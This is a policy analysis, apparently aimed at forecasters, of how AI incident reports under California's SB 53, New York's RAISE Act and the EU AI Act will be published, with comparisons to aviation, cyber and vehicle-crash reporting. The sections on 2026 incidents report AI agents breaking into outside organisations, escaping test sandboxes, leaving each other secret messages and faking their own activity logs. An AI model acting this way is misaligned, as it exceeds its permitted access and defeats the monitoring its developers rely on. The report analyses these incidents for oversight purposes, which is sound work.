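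ENISA's online statistics combine telecom incidents with reports from other sectors. In CERT.at's *Incident Reporting* (2026), Otmar Lendl of Austria's computer emergency response team criticizes the main chart for mixing data collected under different laws without labelling them. Its first eight years seem to cover only telecom reports, and other sectors appear from 2020. In 2025 malicious actions suddenly overtook system failures as the main cause, and ENISA gave no explanation. Lendl suspects that new EU cybersecurity rules, the NIS 2 Directive, contributed. In Austria's data, voluntary reports involve malicious activity far more often than mandatory ones do, so a change in the mix of reports could by itself shift the reported causes.

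California's summary will also mix mandatory and voluntary reports. If the share of incidents involving loss of control rose from 20% to 50%, the cause might be a change in AI systems or more reports from people who noticed injuries.

Lendl also describes a medium-sized country that reports fewer incidents than Austria. A small country with low thresholds could therefore outweigh several large ones in the EU total. Because ENISA can't disclose national figures, he suggests publishing the spread of reporting rates across countries without naming any of them. That would work fairly well with 27 countries but be much riskier with six developers, since the one with the highest rate might be easy to guess. Lendl concludes that the EU figures aren't fit for decision-making in their present form.

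The telecom series may also be ending in its present form. The NIS 2 Directive repealed its legal basis from 18 October 2024 and combines telecom reporting with that of other sectors. According to ENISA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026), only 18 of the EU's 27 member states had notified full or partial adoption of the directive into national law, and a common framework for incident reporting was still in progress. Each past edition gives forecasters a clear total, but the next one may not count the same things.

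California could usefully follow the format of ENISA's parallel report on trust services, such as electronic signatures. The *Annual Report Trust Services Security Incidents 2024* (2025) has a section of anonymized examples as well as statistics on causes and trends. In California, such examples would help forecasters more than a detailed table, because they would show how Cal OES interprets vague terms such as "loss of control". Cal OES would have to choose them carefully, because a company might recognise a competitor in one.

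### NASA's aviation reports

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can report anything they think made flying less safe. NASA (2017) describes how it removes the names of people and companies, and any other identifying information, before sharing a report. The individual accounts remain available in a public database, so the ASRS anonymizes reports without aggregating them.

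Anonymization works in aviation partly because there are so many reports; NASA had received more than 1.3 million by 2017. A report of a pilot mishearing an altitude could describe thousands of flights, so removing the airline and date hides the flight well. Very few events could match a report of a model copying its own weights, so deleting the developer's name would hide much less.

The number of reports depends heavily on who has a reason to write one. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, offers limited immunity from enforcement to people who report within 10 days. A pilot who has accidentally broken a rule therefore gains from reporting, while one who has only seen a confusing runway sign gains much less. If the FAA made immunity more generous, the count could rise without any change in safety.

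NASA has long cautioned users of the database not to infer how common a problem is from the number of reports about it. Reporting is voluntary, so the reports aren't a representative sample of events. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*, a NASA paper, describes incident report data as "complementary" to data from mandatory, statistical and monitoring systems. In other words, the reports are useful for explaining why problems happen, but other systems are needed to measure how often they happen.

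The ASRS also leaves out the worst events. According to the paper, voluntary systems usually exclude crimes and intentionally unsafe acts, and the ASRS excludes legally defined accidents as well. SB 53 does nearly the opposite, because most of its categories require death or injury. A year with no critical safety incidents would therefore be weak evidence about the smaller failures that the ASRS collects.

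The FAA notes that the database on its portal contains reports from 1988 onward, although the program started 12 years earlier, so counting the entries would not give the total number of reports NASA has received. A forecaster could reasonably predict how many reports NASA will receive in a year, but that number would be a poor answer to a question about dangerous events.

### The US cyber-incident law

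The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, will require companies in sectors such as energy, health care and finance to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). About 316,000 organizations fall within its scope, according to Poireault's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026). CISA must then publish quarterly reports of aggregated, anonymized observations, findings and recommendations. The Act doesn't require these reports to include the number of incidents, but CISA must give congressional leaders the number of reports it receives in monthly briefings, so a politician could make a total public before CISA publishes one.

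None of this has started, because the duty to report depends on a regulation that isn't final. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed target dates in October 2025, May 2026 and September 2026. It sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) estimates that the rule will take effect in early 2027, which is somewhat doubtful given the three missed dates.

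Once reporting begins, the figures will depend heavily on whether CISA counts incidents or filings. Companies will have to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. They must also send supplemental reports when they learn more. A hospital that suffered one ransomware attack, paid the ransom and sent two updates could file four reports, or three if it reported the attack and payment together. The National Law Review also notes an exception for companies that report to another federal agency with which CISA has an information-sharing agreement. CISA could include those incidents in its figures or leave them out.

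CISA's categories may be more consistent than California's. On 9 November it issued a more detailed form for voluntary reports, with questions drawn from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard vocabulary for describing what attackers do. Two companies that suffer the same kind of attack should now describe it in the same terms, so staff can group the reports without interpreting each company's wording. Cal OES has to sort incidents using the developers' own explanations of why they qualify. But the new form will make older and newer CISA figures harder to compare, since a category can grow just because the form now asks about it.

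The CIRCIA reports don't provide any figures for forecasters yet. If they eventually do, the figures may include attacks by AI agents, since a hospital covered by the rule would have to report an agent's break-in if the damage was serious enough. But the hospital may not know that the attacker was an AI agent, so the figures would probably undercount such attacks.

### NHTSA's crash data

NHTSA is more open. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* lists the manufacturers and operators it applies to, and the agency publishes their crash reports individually, with the company's name. The order covers automated driving systems, which do the driving themselves, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. Companies can keep some details confidential, and many published reports omit the account of what happened because the company claimed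 that it contained business secrets.

Named reports let outsiders do much of the checking that an anonymized summary prevents. A forecaster can count one company's crashes, spot duplicate reports, compare the list with police reports or local news, and try to work out why an agency's total looks wrong. If a summary said only that there were "three critical safety incidents", a forecaster who knew of a fourth could not use it to work out why the total differed.

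The published totals can still change. When a company submits several versions of a report, NHTSA uses the latest one, so a correction can move an old crash into another category. Companies had sometimes labelled Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, or the reverse, and the agency has been working with them to fix this. NHTSA also used to sort crashes by the equipment on the car but now sorts them by the system in use before the crash, so a car equipped for automated driving that crashed with only its Level 2 system on would move from one chart to the other. The charts leave out reports that list the system type as unknown, so adding their totals wouldn't give the number of reports.

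Changes to the order also affect the series. Consumer Reports objected in *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* that the new version removed some reporting requirements and did little about underreporting by companies. A fall in reported crashes after the change could mean safer cars, a narrower rule, or companies that missed or withheld more crashes. The data collection needs periodic approval under federal paperwork rules. In its 2026 notice *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, NHTSA asked to reinstate it for three years with modifications.

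A forecaster can get a usable number from NHTSA by counting the reports published as of a fixed date under one version of its crash-reporting order. That number is more useful than anything California is likely to publish about AI incidents, because other people can repeat the count and dispute it. It includes only the crashes that companies reported, so a forecast of all crashes involving automated driving would need to allow for unreported ones.

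## How long after an incident the figures appear

Even an exact total from California or New York will be out of date when it appears. An incident may take anywhere from two months to more than two years to reach a published summary, depending mostly on when in the year the state office finishes reviewing it. This publication lag has five parts:

- discovery, the time until the developer notices the incident, which neither state's law limits
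- reporting, which can take up to 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York
- review by the state office
- the wait for the cut-off, the date after which the office adds no more incidents to that year's summary
- filing, which includes writing the summary, getting approval for it and sending it to legislators

Neither the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack nor the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act sets a deadline for the review or a date for the cut-off.

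### A December incident in California

Suppose a frontier model deceives its developer on 20 December 2026 in a way that counts as a critical safety incident, and the company's engineers find out on 10 January 2027. The report is due at Cal OES by 25 January. The office reviews it in March, before the summary's cut-off, which this example assumes is 30 November. The incident goes into the summary due on 1 January 2028, 377 days after it happened. The developer accounts for 36 of those days. Cal OES has the report for the other 341, and spends most of that time waiting to publish the next annual summary.

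Now suppose that Cal OES has to ask the developer for more information and finishes its review on 10 December 2027, ten days after the cut-off. The incident then goes into the summary due on 1 January 2029, 743 days after it happened and a year later than if the review had met the cut-off.

The shortest realistic lag is about two months. If a developer discovered an incident on the day it happened, 1 November, and Cal OES finished its review by the end of that month, the incident could appear in the summary on 1 January.

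Cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, as the state's November report proposes, would therefore take only 13 days off a lag of 377. More frequent summaries would shorten it much more. The average lag would be about 260 days with an annual summary and about 123 with a quarterly one, assuming that incidents happen evenly through the year, that developers discover them at once and report them after 15 days, and that Cal OES takes 30 days to review each one and a month to write the summary.

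### Why the first total will probably be low

Delays in discovery and review will also push the first total below later ones. Suppose that one critical safety incident happens each month and its review ends three months later. With a cut-off of 30 November 2026, the first summary would include the eight incidents from January to August 2026. The second would include the twelve from September 2026 to August 2027, so the total would rise by half although incidents were no more common. In later years, incidents carried over from the previous autumn offset those that miss the cut-off. The first summary has few or no such incidents, because developers had no duty to report before 2026.

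For the same reason, no single summary will give the number of incidents that happened in 2026. The first will contain some of them, the second will contain more, and an incident that a developer discovers very late could appear in the third. Cal OES could sort its totals by the year incidents happened, because its form has a field for the date, but SB 53 doesn't require this.

### The same calculation for New York

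New York's first summary is due on 1 January 2028. For example, a critical safety incident might happen on 20 January 2027, and the developer might know enough by 10 February to reasonably believe that it has occurred. The report would then be due at the DFS office by 13 February. If the office reviewed it in April, the incident would appear in the first summary, 346 days after it happened. If the review ran past the cut-off, the incident would appear in the next summary, on 1 January 2029, after 712 days.

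| Example | Incident | Discovery | Report due | Review finished | Summary due | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, prompt review | 20 December 2026 | 10 January 2027 | 25 January 2027 | March 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 377 days |
| California, late review | 20 December 2026 | 10 January 2027 | 25 January 2027 | 10 December 2027 | 1 January 2029 | 743 days |
| New York, prompt review | 20 January 2027 | 10 February 2027 | 13 February 2027 | April 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 346 days |
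| New York, late review | 20 January 2027 | 10 February 2027 | 13 February 2027 | 10 December 2027 | 1 January 2029 | 712 days |

It is less clear whether the December incident from the California example must be reported in New York, because the RAISE Act takes effect between the incident and its discovery. The Act requires a report within 72 hours of a determination that an incident "has occurred" and doesn't exclude earlier events, which suggests that the developer should report it by 13 January 2027. The developer could argue that it had no duty to New York when the incident happened. If the Act does apply, the incident would be in both states' summaries on 1 January 2028, and otherwise only in California's.

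New York's list of large frontier developers should appear much sooner than its first incident total. The DFS office must maintain a public list of those that have filed disclosure statements, and they can't operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement. The Act sets no date for the list, but it could appear during 2027. Forecasters would then know roughly how many large companies the first incident total covers before they see it.

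### What "beginning January 1, 2027" means

All of these dates treat 1 January as a deadline, as the state's register of agency reports does, although SB 53's word "beginning" could also make it the earliest date the duty applies. The law on the register supports the deadline reading, because Public.law's *Government Code section 10242.5* describes the listed date as the one on which a report "is to be completed and filed". But whoever made the entry may simply have copied the only date in the clause.

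Other laws support the looser reading because they give Cal OES plainer deadlines. *Education Code section 35266*, on Public.law, requires the office's cybersecurity center to report on cyberattacks against schools "annually, by January 1". Another provision, on Counsel Stack, requires reports on cybersecurity grants "no later than" 31 December of particular years. In 2025, CalMatters described the AI incident reporting duty loosely, writing that the office would produce the report "starting in 2027".

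On the looser reading, however, Cal OES could file its first summary as late as 31 December 2027, almost two years after developers began reporting, and still be on time. Even on the deadline reading, a delay of a few days would mean little, because 1 January 2027 is a Friday and a public holiday, and Governor-elect Becerra takes office on the next working day, 4 January.

If Cal OES kept its cut-off of 30 November 2027 but filed the summary on 30 June 2028, the December incident would take 558 days to appear instead of 377. If it filed its first summary on 30 June 2027 with a cut-off at the end of May, the same incident would appear after 192 days, because Cal OES had reviewed it in March. A later filing date wouldn't always make the lag longer, so a forecaster needs to know the cut-off as well as the filing date. Cal OES might state the cut-off only in the summary itself.

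### How punctually California agencies file

California agencies file most of their mandated reports late or not at all, at least according to the state's own register. In December 2024 CalMatters counted 867 reports that had been due since the start of that year. Agencies had not filed 84% of them with the Office of Legislative Counsel, which keeps the register. Of the 138 they had filed, 68 were late, so about 8% of the total had arrived on time. An earlier CalMatters count, published in February 2024, covered 1,118 reports due over the previous year. More than 70% were missing, and about half of the rest were late.

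These counts probably exaggerate the problem. Some agencies told CalMatters that they had finished their reports but hadn't filed them properly, and nobody knows how many missing reports this explains. Some reports in the December count were also only days overdue. The counts are better evidence about whether a report will appear in the register on time than about whether it will be written at all.

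A finished report can reach legislators late. The California Highway Patrol had to report by 1 January 2022 on a law that exempted some farm vehicles from inspection. It completed the report in October 2021 but didn't release it until August 2022, a day after legislators voted to renew the exemption. Assemblymember Tom Lackey, who wrote the renewal bill, said he might have written it differently if he had seen the report. The same could happen with SB 53 in 2027 if legislators vote on a wider definition of a critical safety incident before Cal OES releases figures under the current one.

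Understaffing also causes delays. California's Secretary of State had six months after each election to report on counties that had adopted a new voting system, but didn't file the reports on the 2020 election until 2022. The deputy Secretary of State blamed a staff shortage as more counties adopted the system. Cal OES could face a similar problem if AI incident reports increase faster than the staff who review them.

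Agencies seem to face few consequences for missing a deadline. A 2025 bill on LegiPlex proposed letting the Legislature withhold money from agencies that don't report on time, which suggests its author thought the existing pressure was too weak.

### Cal OES's own record

The closest precedent for the AI summary is Cal OES's annual *Cal-CSIC Local Educational Agency Cybersecurity Report*, which covers cyberattacks against schools. It comes from the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, whose Cal OES web page also links to the portal for AI incident reports. Schools report attacks that affect more than 500 pupils or staff, and the center must summarize the "types and number" of attacks, so the center has experience turning incident reports into an annual count.

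Cal OES's page of reports to the Legislature lists one edition of the school report under 2024 and another under 2025. On 23 August 2026 the page had nothing under 2026, although an edition had been due by 1 January. This doesn't show that the report was late, because Cal OES may have filed it in December 2025 and listed it under that year. The page also lists a report on cybersecurity grants for the 2022–23 fiscal year under 2024. That report was due by 31 December 2024, so its listing is some evidence that Cal OES files on time.

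An annual report can also cover several years at once. Cal OES's *Cal-CSIC Activities and Outcomes Report*, from the same center, was due by 1 February 2024 and covers 2021, 2022 and 2023. If Cal OES missed a year of AI summaries, its next one could cover two years, because SB 53 calls for the incidents reviewed "since the preceding report". A total of nine incidents over two years might not show how many belonged to each. The Department of Parks and Recreation also combined years in a report on a boating fund, sent to legislators in July 2026, that covered 2021–22 and 2022–23.

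That filing is in the California State Assembly's *Record of State and Local Agency Reports* (2026). The record also shows that Cal OES's own page can be out of date, since it includes a Cal OES grant program report dated 3 July 2026 that the page still didn't list seven weeks later. Public.Law's text of section 9795 requires Cal OES to post the report, so the agency had either failed to do so or posted it elsewhere on its site.

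### Whether California has filed its first summary

Cal OES doesn't appear to have filed its first summary yet. The Legislative Data Center's entry for it was still blank on 7 August 2026, and Cal OES's page didn't list it on 23 August. Even on the stricter reading, the summary isn't due until 1 January 2027.

The 8% rate from CalMatters' count probably understates the chance that Cal OES will file on time, because the AI summary will attract more attention than most mandated reports. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom also told CalMatters in 2024 that agencies can prioritize a report if legislative staff say they need it urgently, and legislators who want to amend SB 53 in 2027 would have good reason to ask. Even so, the summary seems less likely than not to be online by 1 January, though it seems likely to appear at some point in 2027. The change of governor makes the timing harder to predict,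 because the outgoing administration may want to publish before it leaves, or the report may have to wait for new officials to approve it.

### Where no publication date exists

For incidents reported under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, nobody can calculate a publication lag in advance, because the article doesn't require the AI Office to publish anything. Suppose a general-purpose model contributes to a death on 20 December 2026, and its provider learns of the model's role on 10 January 2027. If the provider has signed the Code of Practice, it must report the death by 20 January. The Commission's general report on the Act is due by 2 August 2029, 956 days after the death, and needn't mention incidents.

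A forecaster therefore has to estimate both whether and when a European figure will appear. If, for example, the Commission had a 20% chance each year of deciding to publish a total, the chance that it would do so within three years would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A published total might cover every report since the duty began in August 2025, so its incidents could range from a few weeks to several years old.

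## What silence from a regulator shows

A forecaster who looks for California's first summary may find a zero, a description without a number, or nothing. None of these would show that AI companies had a year without serious incidents. During 2026, AI agents broke into several outside organizations, and in August a state official said that disclosures of the break-ins known by then were voluntary and not required by the law.

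### Five explanations for a zero

A zero or a missing figure can have five explanations:

1. Nothing happened.
2. Something happened, but it fell below the legal threshold.
3. A reportable incident happened, but nobody reported it.
4. Somebody reported the incident, but the office didn't finish reviewing it before the summary's cut-off.
5. The office reviewed the incident but withheld it from the summary.

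If nothing happened or the event fell below the threshold, zero is the correct number of critical safety incidents, though it can mislead readers who take "critical safety incident" to mean any alarming event. In the other three cases a reportable incident did occur, so zero is the wrong answer to a question about how many happened, though it may be the right answer to one about how many the office reviewed.

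A regulator that withholds information is more likely to leave out a figure than to publish a zero. If Cal OES had reviewed one incident and judged it too sensitive to mention, it couldn't truthfully write that it had reviewed none. But it could write that it had "no incidents to report", which a hurried reader would take to mean the same thing.

A figure can also be missing for reasons unrelated to the number of incidents. The summary may be late, as many California reports are, or it may describe incidents without counting them. In the EU, Article 55 does not require the AI Office to publish a total, so the office's silence is to be expected whether there were few incidents or many.

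### The attack on Hugging Face as a reporting case

The attack on Hugging Face is the best test so far, because outsiders know roughly what happened and what the state concluded. OpenAI's agents took about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to a Politico article quoted in the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

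If the attack was a critical safety incident, OpenAI had 15 days from discovery to report it to Cal OES. It had discovered its role by 21 July at the latest, so a report was due by 5 August. At an Assembly committee hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES, whether any reports had come into the state's portal (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Snow replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53.

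It isn't entirely clear which threshold Snow meant. He was referring to something Bauer-Kahan had mentioned, and she had said earlier that no company met the law's thresholds when it passed. Her next question combined tests for whether the law covers a company, such as its spending, with tests for how much harm an incident causes. If Snow meant that the law didn't cover OpenAI at all, a zero in the summary would be nearly useless, because the law would cover hardly anyone.

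He more likely meant that the attack wasn't serious enough. Cal OES later told Mission Local that SB 53 doesn't make every cybersecurity incident reportable, which is a point about which incidents the law covers. OpenAI also seems to accept that the law applies to it. In February a watchdog accused it of breaking SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it complied, which it would be unlikely to say if it thought the law didn't cover it.

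Cal OES reached its view before the facts were settled. At the same hearing, OpenAI's John Lindsay said he couldn't give a "categorical legal or policy classification" of the attack because the company was still finalizing its investigation. Later that month, METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. It is unclear whether Cal OES reconsidered after METR's report.

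### What the exclusion for evaluations covers

SB 53's exclusion for evaluations appears only in its deception category, which covers a model that deceives its developer "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". If a model escaped during a test and somebody died, the developer would still have to report a loss of control. Some press accounts describe the exclusion too broadly and suggest that the law didn't cover the attack because it happened during a test. KQED wrote that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local described the reporting duty as limited to incidents outside an evaluation.

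Arnold and Llerena (2026) check the attack against each condition of the deception category in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an article first published by Lawfare. OpenAI's evaluation measured how well its models could hack. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI hadn't designed it to provoke deception, so the exclusion for evaluations designed to do so arguably doesn't apply.

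They were less sure that the agents had deceived OpenAI. When they wrote in July, public accounts didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions, and the agents might just have used every available means to solve the task. The faked logs make deception easier to argue, because an agent that falsifies a record of its own activity is interfering with its developer's monitoring.

The hardest condition to meet is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena note that the attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries, which is far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the statute. One could argue that an unsupervised attack on a real company is evidence of that risk before anyone gets hurt. Cal OES's conclusion is defensible, but it probably depends on this phrase, and an official who read the phrase differently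 could call a similar attack reportable.

An earlier incident fits the exclusion better. According to KQED, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos escaped a closed test system in April after a researcher dared it to escape and make contact. It then worked out, in several steps, how to reach the wider internet. The exclusion could plausibly cover the escape, because the researcher had invited it, but whether it would cover the extra steps, which nobody had asked for, is less clear.

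These details affect how to interpret a count of zero reports, because developers may make the same mistake as the press. Snow told the hearing that the break-ins all happened while companies were training or testing their models. A company that believed the law exempted all testing would report none of them, even if an agent had injured someone. The Assembly's background paper could also mislead developers and legislators, because it describes the reporting duty as covering death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage and omits deception.

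### How many reports Cal OES has received

Cal OES doesn't appear to have disclosed how many incident reports it has received. Its portal page explains how to submit them but gives no count, and Snow didn't give one when Bauer-Kahan asked. His answer suggests the total was small, possibly zero, on 10 August, since an office holding several reports could easily have answered yes. But he may have been avoiding the subject because developers submit reports confidentially.

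Snow's testimony also suggests that the reporting system was still taking shape more than seven months after the duty began. After the summer's incidents, his staff briefed frontier developers on their obligations under SB 53 and scheduled more meetings. They were still establishing standard procedures for responding to reports. If developers needed that briefing, some may have missed a reportable event earlier in the year. So zero reports for 2026 would be weaker evidence of a year without incidents than zero reports for a later year, when companies and officials have had more practice.

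Bauer-Kahan's remark that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 is not strong evidence of concealment. She didn't name a company that had hidden a reportable incident, and legislators see incident reports only if Cal OES or the Attorney General sends them. Her committee would have known just as little if every developer had obeyed the law and had nothing to report.

### How the incidents of 2026 became public

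Cal OES hasn't published any figures, so the incidents that became known in other ways are the best available guide to what a summary might miss.

| Incident | Event | First disclosure | Days between | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 16 July | 7 from the first action | Hugging Face, then OpenAI on 21 July |
| Pre-release OpenAI model escapes its sandbox and posts to GitHub | Unclear | 20 July | Unclear | OpenAI |
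| Anthropic's models enter three organizations' systems | From April | 30 July | 91 to 120 for the earliest | Anthropic |
| Meta's AI systems gain unauthorized access to outside systems | Unclear | By 10 August | Unclear | Meta |
| OpenAI's agents hijack a German website | May | September | More than 90 | Reuters |
| Anthropic model sends police a false tip | July | Early October | About 60 to 100 | Anthropic, to the police |

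The April date for Anthropic's incidents comes from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The table is probably incomplete, and it can't include undisclosed incidents, so typical delays may be longer than it shows.

No public authority was the first to disclose any of these incidents. The attack on Hugging Face became public within days because the company noticed it and chose to disclose it. The German case took more than three months to become public, and did so only through reporters. An agent that hijacked a website in September 2026 might similarly go unnoticed until December or January, after any plausible cut-off for the first summary.

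A company can honestly report no incidents when some have occurred. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered real organizations' systems. If Cal OES had asked Anthropic in early July about break-ins, the company could have sincerely answered that it knew of none.

The law might not have covered all of these cases even if someone had been hurt. Anthropic's Kyla Guru told the hearing that one of the models involved wasn't a frontier model. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites Politico's reporting that none of the break-ins disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta triggered SB 53. Mission Local reports that the German website case didn't trigger it either.

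A company's silence is also weak evidence when the company has no duty to disclose incidents. Meta hadn't disclosed any break-ins when KQED reported on the attack in July, but by 10 August Snow was listing Meta alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. A forecaster who took Meta's silence in July as a sign that its models were well contained would have been shown to be wrong within weeks.

### How much a zero should change a forecast

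Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence, can show how much a published zero should change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that at least one reportable incident happened in 2026. The forecaster also thinks the summary would have a 60% chance of showing zero if an incident happened, and would certainly show zero if none did. A published zero should then lower the forecaster's probability of an incident from 50% to 37.5%.

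If a reportable incident happens in 50 of 100 years like this one, and the published summary shows zero incidents in 30 of those 50 years and in all 50 years without an incident, then 80 years have a published zero. An incident happened in 30 of those 80, so a published zero lowers the probability of an incident from 50% to 30/80, or 37.5%.

Even if each stage of reporting works fairly well, the published summary can have a 60% chance of missing an incident. Suppose the developer has an 80% chance of discovering the incident and a 70% chance of then recognising it as reportable and reporting it, and Cal OES has an 80% chance of reviewing the report before the cut-off and a 90% chance of then including it in the published figure. The chance that the summary includes the incident is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 40%. All four numbers are guesses, and someone who knows more about the companies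 or the office could replace them with better estimates.

The table shows the probability that a reportable incident happened after the summary shows zero.

| Probability before the summary | 10% chance of missing it | 30% chance | 60% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| 50% | 9% | 23% | 37.5% | 47% |
| 80% | 29% | 55% | 71% | 78% |

A count of zero incidents from an unreliable reporting system shouldn't much change the forecast of someone who was already fairly sure that an incident had happened. A forecaster who started at 80% and thinks the system misses 60% of incidents should still be at 71%. If the system missed only 10% of incidents, the same count would lower the forecast to 29%.

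A count of zero is stronger evidence against many incidents than against one. If three reportable incidents happened and each had an independent 60% chance of being missed, the chance of missing all three would be 0.6³, or about 22%. But the misses may not be independent. If the 60% mostly reflects the chance that one developer's lawyers read the deception category narrowly, they would leave out all three incidents together, and the chance of a zero would stay close to 60%.

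The same problem limits what a second state can add. If New York also published a zero for the same period, and had an independent 60% chance of missing an incident, the probability would fall from 37.5% to about 26%. But according to Arnold and Llerena, New York and Illinois use the same definition as California. A developer that didn't think an event was reportable in California would probably reach the same conclusion in New York, so a second zero should move a forecaster by much less than the calculation suggests. A zero from the EU would be more useful because its definition is broader, if the AI Office ever published one.

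A missing summary is even weaker evidence of an incident. Suppose Cal OES has a 70% chance of publishing late if it has an incident to summarize and a 60% chance if it has none, because an empty summary is quicker to approve. A late summary would then raise the probability of an incident from 50% to about 54%. If the two chances were equal, a late summary wouldn't change the probability.

These figures cover only incidents that meet the statutory definition. A zero would be almost no evidence about wider questions, such as whether an AI agent broke into an outside company in 2026. Several agents did, and a zero is still likely because of how the state reads the law.

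### What would make a zero informative

Cal OES could make its zero counts more useful without any change in the law. If it wrote "We received seven reports, reviewed all of them by 30 November and found that none met the definition", forecasters would know that there was no backlog and that some events had fallen below the threshold. If it wrote "We received no reports", they would know that there was no backlog and that no reports were being withheld, but not whether anything had happened. The office could also explain in a sentence or two how it interprets "materially increased catastrophic risk", so that forecasters could tell what kind of event a zero excludes.

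Improving only the state's part would have a limited effect. If Cal OES reviewed every report in time and withheld nothing, the chance of missing an incident in the example would fall from 60% to 44%, and a reported zero would lower the probability of an incident from 50% to about 31%. If developers instead discovered 95% of incidents and correctly reported 95% of those, while the state performed as before, a reported zero would lower the probability to about 26%. With both improvements, it would lower the probability to about 9%.

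Finding more incidents would probably require a duty to look for them. In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. The Next Web quotes OpenAI's narrow definition of such incidents, which covers conduct that could bypass an outside party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face would probably meet this definition. If companies had to monitor for such conduct, a count of zero incidents would be much stronger evidence that none had occurred than the same count from companies that might not have checked.

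Monitoring also costs money. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the chief executive of AI Squared, which makes AI control systems, says that smaller developers would struggle more than OpenAI to pay for it. If legislators exempted smaller developers for that reason, a count of zero incidents would remain weak evidence about them.

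A lower threshold would help developers report correctly. Arnold and Llerena point out that a company often can't tell whether an event involved deception or showed increased risk until someone has investigated it, yet SB 53 makes the duty to report depend on the answer. They would require developers to report model theft and loss of control even if nobody was harmed, and would allow a simple notice first where a full report would interfere with fixing the problem. Zero counts would then be rarer, and each would be more informative because companies would have fewer reasons to decide that an event didn't qualify.

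They also favour periodic reporting, which could include a requirement to file even when there is nothing to report. At present, a developer that has had no incidents and one that has ignored the law both send Cal OES nothing. If each covered company had to declare every quarter that it had checked and found no incident, the office could publish how many had done so. "Zero incidents, with declarations from all nine covered developers" would be far more informative than "zero incidents" alone. Developers would also take a greater legal risk by making a false declaration than by staying quiet.

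Forecasters can also test the summaries against incidents that become public in other ways. Suppose that in 2027 court cases and news reports revealed four incidents that clearly met the definition, and that the summary's total and descriptions were consistent with all four. A common rule of thumb for small samples adds one success and one failure, which gives an estimated 5/6 chance that the system catches an incident. If the next summary showed zero, a forecaster who had put the probability of an incident at 50% could lower it to about 14%. That figure would be somewhat too low, because incidents that reach the courts or the newspapers are easier for a developer and a regulator to catch than a model's deception of its own developer.

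## Writing forecasting questions on these reports

Forecasters can use an incident summary in three kinds of question. A filing question is about whether the authority will file its summary by a certain date. A content question is about what the summary will contain, such as the number of incidents. An event question is about whether something happened in the world, and the summary is one of the sources that could settle it. Question writers can easily write one kind when they intend another. For example, "Will an AI agent injure someone in 2027, according to Cal OES?" is a content question, though it resembles an event question, because it resolves No if an injury happens but Cal OES never mentions it.

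### Existing questions

No question on Metaculus, Polymarket, Kalshi (a US-regulated prediction market) or Manifold (a play-money prediction market) appears to resolve based on an incident summary from Cal OES, the DFS office or the AI Office. The closest questions are about other official acts.

The Metaculus question *Will the European Commission's AI Office publish a revised draft*, about the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, drew 114 forecasters and resolved No. Outsiders can usually tell whether a document has been published, and a filing question about Cal OES would have the same advantage.

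Manifold's *Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action* resolves Yes if the AI Office or a national authority "publicly announces" a formal enforcement action in 2026 against a provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk. A formal request for information counts as an enforcement action. Traders put the chance at 63% in May. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the Commission's Henna Virkkunen confirmed in an interview in September that the Commission had sent information requests to selected developers of the most advanced models, but the Commission didn't name them.

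A trader betting on No could object that an interview isn't an announcement, or that nobody can check whether an unnamed company has a model with systemic risk. Yes still seems the better resolution, because the requests were reportedly the first use of the Commission's new enforcement powers. Adding a sentence to the criteria, such as "an official's public confirmation counts, even without company names", would have prevented the argument.

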